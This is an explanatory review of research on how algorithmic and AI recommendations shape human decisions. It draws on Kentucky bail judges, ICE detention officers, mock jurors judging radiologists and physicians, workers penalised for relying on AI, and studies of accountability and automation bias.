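If losses count double (λ = 2), c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, then Δ_I = 1 and Δ_II = 3. The threshold for detention falls from 25% to about 14% after a recommendation to detain, and rises to 40% after a recommendation to release. Loss aversion draws people towards the recommendation whether it is to detain or release, whereas fear of an audit mostly makes them more cautious. Loss aversion would also affect someone whose decisions nobody reviewed, so an organisation could not remove it by changing its audits.

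Decision-makers can also have reference points other than the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac suggested that judges were following a long-standing norm of treating youth as a reason for leniency.

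Several experiments fit the model, but most also have simpler explanations. For example, people follow recommendations more closely when they see them before forming an opinion than when they see them afterwards. This could mean that an early recommendation sets the reference point, but anchoring would have the same effect. To isolate the effect of the reference point, a researcher needs a setting where the recommendation changes but people's information about the case does not.

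### Kentucky adds recommendations to existing scores

Albright found a setting close to this in Kentucky's bail system. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state calculated risk scores with the same formula, adding up points for the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions. For instance, a pending case added 7 points and earlier misdemeanour convictions added 2. Judges heard only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

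In June 2011, in response to the growing number of people behind bars, a new state law introduced a recommendation to release everyone below 14 points without money bail (a sum that a defendant has to post to leave jail). The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Because the recommendation was based only on the score, a judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more about that defendant from it.

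Albright derived different predictions from two theories. If recommendations matter only because they convey risk, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, since judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations change the consequences of mistakes, judges should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail and treated high-risk defendants as before.

In Albright's version of the second theory, a recommendation to release reduces the damage a harmful release does to the judge. If someone the judge released commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release. Albright calls this protection reputational cover. In the earlier example, if reputational cover cut the damage to the judge from 3 to 1, the threshold for detention would rise from 25% to 50%.

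In both Albright's account and the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, a harmful release hurts the judge less if it followed the recommendation than if it went against it. McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty for going against the advice, while Albright reduces the blame when the judge followed it. Albright's version suits Kentucky better because the recommendation there was to release, and a judge who ignores it and detains someone needlessly is unlikely to be penalized. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, with no way to show that he would have appeared in court if released.

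### Two ways of measuring the effect

Albright analysed more than 130,000 bail decisions. Under the 2011 law, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of people in jail. She therefore included only offences that could lead to arrest both before and after the law.

Her first method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time. Only low- and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation in June 2011, so she uses the high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened without one. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half from a base of 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13, with estimates between 10 and 20 points.

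The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Albright found no sign of diverging trends before the law, but she had less than three months of earlier data to check, because the state had changed its scoring formula in March 2011.

Her second method focuses on defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 got a recommendation for release. In that period, crossing the cut-off from high to moderate risk raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. This increase cannot all be attributed to the recommendation, because defendants on either side of the cut-off also had different labels, "moderate" and "high", and prior felony convictions were noticeably more common just above it.

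Both of those differences already existed before the law, when no case came with a recommendation and the gap at the cut-off was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 12.7-point gap after the law leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation, a method economists call a difference-in-discontinuities design. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

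### Judges who had ignored the scores

The new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional before. If some judges had never asked about it, the law gave them a recommendation and new information at the same time, and the 6.2 points would include the effect of both.

Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk label before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes there, but defendants on both sides received no recommendation before the law and the same one after it. Crossing the boundary changed the release rate by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. This implies that judges had used the label in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9), assuming that every judge considered it afterwards and that those who had previously ignored it reacted to it as the others did.

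In the remaining 20% of cases, the label "moderate" instead of "high" was new information. Before the law, judges used the label in 80% of cases, and the whole gap at the upper cut-off was 6.5 points, so the label could have been worth at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The new information could therefore explain at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points, of the 6.2-point increase, which leaves 4.6. The recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points in marginal cases, or by 30 to 40%.

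The range of 30 to 40% covers different possible sizes of the label's effect but not sampling error, which was considerable in the estimates from before the law. The calculation also assumes that judges had used the label equally often at both boundaries. The range comes from the April 2025 version of Albright's paper. The November 2024 draft gave 40%, and McKay, using an even earlier draft, gave 50%.

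Albright also looked at defendants who were so clearly low-risk that judges could have learned almost nothing from the label. They faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0, with no past convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points among them, from a base of 66%. This is probably the best evidence that the effect didn't come from the scores, because it doesn't depend on how many judges had previously ignored the scores.

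### Was it about blame?

Albright's data record judges' decisions but not their reasons. She listened to eight sample calls that Kentucky had posted online but had no recordings of the calls in her study. Reduced blame is therefore an inference from the pattern of decisions, which other explanations also fit.

The recommendation may have given judges new information about risk. A risk level such as "moderate" ranks defendants but doesn't show how many at that level miss court, so a recommendation to release could have persuaded judges that moderate-risk defendants were safer than the judges had thought. This explanation is less convincing for defendants with no risk factors, whom judges presumably already considered safe.

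Respect for the law is harder to rule out. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should, regardless of blame. Convenience could also have played a part, since having to give even a brief reason for an override might have deterred an undecided judge. Loss aversion would have the same effect. If the recommendation made release the reference point, judges would see needless detention as a loss and release more people, even if nobody held them responsible for the results.

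Albright cites some evidence from outside Kentucky for the blame explanation. In New York City, observers reported that judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man who had received low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let a patient go after software had flagged them as high-risk. These anecdotes show that people in such jobs think about blame, but not that blame caused the change in Kentucky. The New York judges could just as easily have been describing a legal duty as shifting responsibility.

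Albright also cites research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest gave no information about the next defendant, but it may have made leniency riskier for a judge's reputation. It may also have made violent crime easier to imagine.

A recommendation can have its own effect on a decision even when it doesn't come from software. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a calculation that officials sometimes got wrong. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. Here, too, the judges may have been protecting themselves or trusting the calculation.

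The summary of the Kentucky paper now makes a broader claim than earlier versions did. The November 2024 draft said the results were consistent with reputational cover. The current version, on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website, says they are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", which could fit several of these explanations. Experiments with jurors can test more directly whether other people blame those who override a recommendation.

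### Removing a recommendation

Kentucky added a recommendation to release, whereas ICE removed that option from its own tool on June 5, 2017. The tool could previously recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor. After the change, it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases and referred the rest.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after the change. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention in many more cases.

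This is what we would expect if the tool's recommendations gave officers reputational cover. Before the change, an officer who released someone could often point to the tool's recommendation. Afterwards, releasing the same person usually meant overriding a recommendation to detain. A gradual shift in the kinds of people ICE arrested is unlikely to explain such a sudden fall, because the change happened on a single day.

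As part of the same change, however, ICE also altered how the tool scored flight risk and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Officers therefore received different information as well as different recommendations, and Hausman acknowledges that he could not separate the effects of the two. In Kentucky the scoring stayed the same, so Albright's study is the better test of the effect of a recommendation alone.

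Officers may also have understood the new software as an order. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it removed the release recommendation to match a presidential executive order. That order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their immigration cases continued. An officer who detained more people after June 2017 could have been following the administration's policy, with little thought for who would be blamed if a release went wrong.

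Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. This fits a model in which only risky overrides carry an extra penalty, but it would also fit if officers simply preferred detention. Criminal court judges showed the opposite pattern in a study Hausman cites, overriding more than half of the recommendations to detain and only 12% of the recommendations to release.

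Hausman suggests that the difference may be that ICE officers answer to supervisors and judges do not. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who had ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, so some of the fall in releases came from the supervisors' own decisions. Officers may also have ordered fewer releases because they thought supervisors would probably reverse them.

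## How others judge those who override and those who comply

Kentucky's judges and ICE's officers may have followed recommendations because they expected blame for a wrong override, but we can't tell from their decisions whether they were right to expect it. To find out, researchers have described a professional's mistake to members of the public, varied what the AI had advised, and asked whether the professional was at fault. Other researchers have studied a risk of complying, which is that a worker who nearly always accepts an AI's advice can appear to have no judgment of their own. Fear of looking dependent in this way encourages people to override.

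### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a cancer in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

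Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system was wrong.

In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants found the radiologist liable when there was no AI, 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed. In the cancer case, the figures were 78.7% when the AI had flagged the abnormality and 63.5% when it had not.

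The brain-bleed radiologist therefore fared about 17 percentage points worse after contradicting a correct AI than with no AI, and only about 6 points better after agreeing with a wrong one. With at most 270 or so people per version, the 6-point difference could easily be chance. In this case, the AI mostly added to the radiologist's legal risk.

Jurors had some reason to be harsher when the AI had flagged the bleed. A correct flag shows that the bleed was detectable, and it gave the radiologist a warning that was missing from the other versions. Jurors might have been just as harsh if the warning had come from a human colleague, but none of the five versions included one, so the experiment can't show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

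Bernstein suspects that people overestimate AI and think of it as "magic". The results for error rates support him. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so if they knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. People who know that some all-clear results will be wrong may find it easier to see a missed bleed as an ordinary error.

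Bernstein also reports that participants were more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the AI when they were told its error rates. The relevant figure here is the share of flags that are false alarms. If half of a system's flags are false, a radiologist has to dismiss many of them to do the job properly, and will occasionally dismiss a correct one. Jurors who know only that the flag in this case was correct cannot take this into account.

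### The same mistake after two readings

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a second experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026, again used the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. According to the preprint, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

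In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, the standard of care a doctor legally owes a patient. After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided the radiologist had not met it, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two readings.

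The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in both versions, so the 22-point gap must come from how participants judged the process. The figure for two readings is also close to the 50 to 56% for radiologists in the first experiment who had not contradicted an AI. An earlier reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

It isn't clear whether participants were rewarding the second radiologist for spending more effort on the scan or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a version in which the radiologist read the scan twice, both times after seeing the AI's result.

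Grayson Baird, one of the researchers quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, argues that the blame for wrongly disagreeing with AI discourages radiologists from disagreeing at all, and that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

Doctors in other specialties expect blame too. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, physicians worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI tool's conclusion. One physician expected that a psychiatrist who trusted a faulty system would still be at fault if the patient died.

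### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

An AI's treatment advice can be right or wrong, like a flag on a scan, but it can also be standard or unusual. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors would have done, so some legal scholars expected doctors to face a greater risk of liability if they accepted unusual advice from an AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with about 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

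Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the dose the patient received harmed her in every version of the story. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

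*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany, including 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, grouped by the treatment the patient received.

| Treatment given | AI had recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
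|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 data, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, both for standard treatment (5.77 compared with 4.55) and for nonstandard treatment (5.09 compared with 3.87). That was almost twice the effect of giving the standard treatment, which raised the rating by 0.68 points.

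A physician who receives a standard recommendation can follow both the advice and standard care. When the recommendation is nonstandard, the physician must choose between them, and legal scholars would have advised keeping to standard care. Participants in 2020 rated physicians who did that slightly lower than those who accepted the nonstandard advice (4.55 compared with 5.09). In a later US sample, the two ratings were statistically equivalent.

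Tobia and colleagues interpret the physicians in their scenarios as having either accepted bad AI advice or rejected good AI advice. Participants were more forgiving of those who accepted bad advice. This matches the radiology experiments, and McLaughlin and Spiess assume the same difference in blame when they add an extra penalty for mistakes made against a recommendation.

The penalty for rejecting the AI's advice was much smaller in the later US sample, at 0.42 points for either treatment. People may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, but the wording of the question had also changed. In the original study, a third of the participants failed comprehension checks, and excluding them left groups of 401 and 284 that may no longer have been comparable. Tobia and colleagues got similar results when they included everyone.

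The German physicians were more lenient than laypeople overall, but they also rated a physician lower for rejecting a standard recommendation than for accepting it (5.31 compared with 6.03). The penalty for overriding is therefore not limited to people who know little about medicine. Physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides a case.

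### Vignettes and verdicts

All of these results come from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants judge alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts, who might explain why a sensible doctor would reject an AI's advice, and then debate the case with each other. Participants in the treatment studies gave ratings instead of a verdict. Most average ratings were well above the midpoint of 4, so a typical participant thought even a physician who overrode the AI had made a defensible choice.

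The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would lose in court. Comparisons between versions of a case are more informative, because the versions omit the same features of a trial. Researchers have few alternatives because, as Penn State points out, most malpractice cases settle out of public view and the rest can take years. Jurors' attitudes still matter in cases that settle, because what each side will accept depends partly on what it thinks a jury would do.

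*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's public health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review also warns that doctors could be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, and for disregarding available information if they reject correct advice.

### Blame without control

Even in the radiology case where the AI had missed the bleed, half the mock jurors held the radiologist liable. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the human operator of an automated system for failures the operator could do little to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

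One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

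Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters and skimped on valve testing, and the designers had built a misleading control room. The operators' decision to override the safety system made a simpler news story than these failures.

People can also be blamed for not overriding a machine. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges.

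Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so these cases don't show how common the pattern is. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence from four studies. About 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but they weren't told which member had caused it. Participants held a human team member more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

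Studies by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that working with an AI increases a person's share of the blame for a mistake, whether the person follows the AI or overrides it. The effect appeared even when participants imagined being that person, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Participants saw the AI as having less freedom to act differently, which left the human as the one who could have prevented the mistake. However, the studies didn't directly compare people who followed the AI with people who overrode it. They also all used the same kind of bank, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis plans in advance.

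People inside companies agree less about who is to blame. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) summarizes surveys whose answers include the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. In a Wharton study covered in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026), managers said it was unclear who should be responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy.

Some companies may be adding to the confusion by presenting AI as a colleague. In a survey by Emma Wiles and colleagues, 31% of 1,261 human resources and finance managers said they already presented AI as a teammate or employee, according to MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the org chart*. In the researchers' experiment, this practice shifted accountability away from humans. Managers who reviewed the work of an "AI employee" were also 44% more likely to pass it on for further review instead of checking it themselves,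 according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. One participant said colleagues blamed errors on an AI system called Kevin.

An employee who followed bad advice may avoid criticism from teammates by blaming Kevin. This is unlikely to help much with outsiders if they react as the participants in the bank studies did.

### When an evaluator can see who relies on AI

The jurors in these experiments judged a single mistake, but managers often judge a worker's record over many decisions, including the correct ones. That record may show how often the worker followed the AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested whether workers would reject good advice to avoid looking dependent on it.

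Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and analysed data from 449 of them. For $10, each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear", "bicycle" and "oven". For each image, the worker chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could switch to it if the two differed. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

The workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that the company would invite 30% of them back at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only the percentage of their final answers that were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all of them that the specialist's instructions were to predict who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

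| Measure | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's advice | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible rejected about four more recommendations per 100 images and ended up with nearly three fewer correct answers. These falls in switching and final accuracy are unlikely to be due to chance, though chance could easily explain the difference in first answers.

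Workers lost accuracy by rejecting the AI's advice because the AI was much better at the task. Workers and the AI disagreed on about 47% of images, and Almog's figures imply that the AI was right in at least two-thirds of those cases. A worker who always accepted its answer would have scored 85%, better than the average in either group, so even workers who had no reason to hide their reliance on the AI relied on it too little.

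Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible rejected more of its advice, and their extra overrides were no better than random ones. Almog simulated what would have happened if workers whose reliance was hidden had rejected a random 14% of the recommendations they had accepted. Their average gain from the AI would have fallen from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the actual gain of 20.3 points among workers whose reliance was visible.

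### What workers thought their reliance revealed

Almog expected workers to worry less if the specialist already thought well of them, so half of the workers whose reliance was visible learned that the company had assured the specialist of their strong record on Upwork. Switching fell by 4.6 points in this half and by 4.0 points in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Many workers later said the assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

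An assurance about past jobs may also have addressed the wrong worry. After the task, workers chose one sentence for the company to include in its public feedback on their profile, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Among workers whose reliance on the AI was hidden, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those told that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

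Almog concludes that workers feared heavy reliance would make them look unsure of their own judgment. However, the instructions had reminded these workers that employers might be concerned about heavy reliance and that the sentence could help with this, so the reminder may have caused some of the shift. Effort also remained the most popular choice in both groups. A later questionnaire supports Almog's conclusion more strongly. The 284 workers surveyed rated confidence in one's judgment as the least important of the three traits to show employers for jobs in general, but the most important for jobs done with AI.

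The workers were right to expect a penalty for relying on AI, at least from people like themselves. Almog brought back 93 of them to score 20 other workers based on their accuracy and their reliance on AI. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with a worker they scored highly, and they earned more if that worker did well in the next round, so they had a financial reason to care only about accuracy. On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, while an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one wrong answer.

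Almog's model shows what a penalty of this size would do to a worker who expected it. A worker who cares about the score should switch whenever

confidence in own answer ≤ AI's accuracy − penalty for switching

If nobody sees the worker switch to the AI's answer, the penalty is zero, and the worker should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own answer. With a penalty of 0.36, the threshold falls to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure would then keep their own answer, even though switching would raise their chance of being right by 25 points, because the evaluator's penalty is equivalent to losing 36 points.

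The evaluators may have had some reason to prefer workers who relied less on the AI. If two workers reach the same final accuracy, the one who relied less on the AI probably had better answers to begin with, and an employer might reasonably value this. But the job was to repeat the same task with the same AI, and lower reliance alone led evaluators to rank some profiles above others that were 10 percentage points more accurate.

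The experiment was also limited to a half-hour job for a stranger. Telling workers that the specialist would see how often they switched may have suggested that switching was a bad sign, though a real employer that displayed this figure would create the same impression. Almog argues that the instructions to judge only accuracy probably made the effect smaller than it would be in an ordinary job, where managers have vaguer criteria.

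### Penalties for AI users in other jobs

Other research finds that people think less of colleagues who use AI, though most of this research concerns tools like ChatGPT that help produce work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

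In the first experiment, people who imagined using AI at work expected their managers and colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used another tool. In the second, the 1,215 participants did rate employees who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than employees who got help from a person or no help at all.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well the candidate they chose performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while those who used it often tended to prefer candidates who used it every day. In the fourth, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users had a slight advantage.

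The penalty also appears when reviewers can see the finished work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, gave reviewers identical computer code and varied only how the engineer had supposedly written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such differences by age or gender, so it is unclear whether the penalty is larger for some groups. The consequences may also extend beyond ratings. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people were less willing to help colleagues who worked with AI, because they saw those colleagues as dependent on it.

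These studies don't apply directly to people who follow recommendations at work. Colleagues may suspect that an employee who chose to have a chatbot write a report saved some effort by doing so, but a radiologist whose hospital has installed detection software didn't choose it, and reading the AI's result adds to the work. Reif also notes that participants judged strangers on first impressions, and that people who already knew an employee to be hard-working might react less strongly. Almog's experiment is closer to a reviewer's situation, because all the workers had the same AI and differed only in how often they accepted its answer.

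### When each cost is likely to dominate

The blame a person can expect for overriding advice depends on how likely the override is to be wrong, how likely people are to learn of both the error and the advice, and how much more harshly they judge the error because the advice was right. If someone is counting how often a person agrees with the advice, complying gradually damages that person's reputation, whether or not an error occurs.

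Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance that a flagged scan shows a bleed. A missed bleed is almost certain to be discovered, and the AI's flag will be on record. If missing it would bring 100 units of extra blame, dismissing the flag carries an expected blame of about 5 units. Accepting the flag might carry only 0.1, because it adds one more agreement to a record of thousands, so the radiologist has a strong personal reason to order another test.

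Almog's workers had more reason to worry about following the AI than about overriding it. The specialist would see only totals, including how often they switched to the AI's advice, so a mistake made against that advice would look like any other and carry no extra blame. The jurors in Bernstein's experiments saw one disastrous case and didn't know how often the radiologist usually agreed with the AI. Each design therefore removed the penalty that the other measured, so the results can't show which penalty is larger in a job that has both.

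Blame will probably matter more where a single error can cause serious harm and investigators can find out what the system recommended, as in medicine or bail decisions. The wish to look independent will probably matter more in frequent, low-stakes decisions, where nobody examines individual errors but a manager can see how often each person agrees with the system. That wish should also be weaker under managers who use AI themselves, since they will be less bothered by an employee who relies on it if the hiring experiment generalizes.

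Some jobs have both pressures. A hospital might track how often each doctor agrees with the software and also face a lawsuit over any one case. Doctors there could reduce both risks by following every warning, because ignoring a correct one is dangerous, and showing their independence by overriding the software only to order extra tests for patients it had cleared.

Recording a first opinion before seeing the advice has different effects on how others judge overriding and complying. In the brain-bleed case, it protected a radiologist who then contradicted the AI. In Almog's study, the record of workers' first answers let an evaluator count how often they had changed their minds.

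## Whether being held accountable makes people check the advice

Employers and regulators often hold reviewers accountable for the final decision, hoping they will check the system's advice more carefully. Accountability can have this effect, but it can also change a decision without anyone looking at more evidence. A loan officer who expects to explain a decision might read the applicant's bank statements, or might just choose the answer that is easier to defend.

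### When accountability improves thinking

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision, whatever the outcome. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. For accountability to help, he said, people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

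These conditions matter because people under scrutiny can often avoid thinking hard. If they know what the audience believes, they can agree with it, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. If they have already committed themselves to an answer, they can look for arguments that support it. Someone who can do neither has to anticipate objections from every side, and the best way to prepare for them is to examine the evidence.

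In their chapter for the National Academies, Tetlock and Mellers write that accountability may change how people think or only what they say they think. A loan officer under scrutiny may follow a recommendation while privately believing it is wrong.

This theory implies that accountability should make people follow a system's advice more often if they believe their audience trusts the system. Suppose the loan officer cares about being right, so that any mistake has a personal cost of 1. The officer's managers trust the lending system, and their reviews add a cost of 1 for a mistake made by following it and 3 for a mistake made by overriding it. The total costs are then 2 and 4. If q is the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right, then

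expected cost of overriding = 4 × q

expected cost of following = 2 × (1 − q)

The officer should override a recommendation only if q, the chance that it is right, is below one third. Without the managers' reviews, each mistake would carry a loss of 1 and the threshold would be one half. An officer who thinks a recommendation has a 40% chance of being right would therefore override it without the reviews but follow it with them. Doubling the weight of the reviews would lower the threshold to 30%.

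These managers could also discourage checking. An officer who will follow the system almost regardless of what the bank statements show has little reason to open them. If the officer doesn't know what the managers think of the system, both mistakes seem equally risky, so the threshold stays at one half and the officer can reduce the expected blame only by making fewer mistakes.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make a similar argument in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* about managers who must account for the figures they report. These managers may rely on an algorithm partly because they expect the people they answer to will value its advice, and anticipating other people's preferences can make decisions worse.

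### Students who had to justify their performance

In the best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced omission and commission errors. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that the accountable students also checked the automated aid more often.

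This arrangement met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The students knew before they started that they would be accountable, and they had no obvious reason to think the researchers wanted them to trust the aid. Extra effort could also improve their performance in the flight task, because a glance at a gauge showed whether the aid was right.

A smaller experiment provides similar evidence. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. This is consistent with accountable students noticing more of the aid's mistakes. The comparison is imprecise, though,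 because the 52 students were divided by both reliability and accountability.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) points out that the researcher was present in both experiments and acted as an authority figure. The students may have been responding partly to that person. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not significantly in the combined score.

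Wilkins's participants had no advice to check, so the experiment shows only that accountability can affect how people work with a machine when no authority figure is present. People who expected an interview did not feel significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Wilkins notes that most experiments on accountability are short, so nobody knows how long the effects last. An employee who checks carefully in the first week of a new review policy may stop by the third month, particularly if nobody asks for an explanation.

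### Pilots who felt accountable

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment in which professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had described the same pattern in students and commercial pilots.

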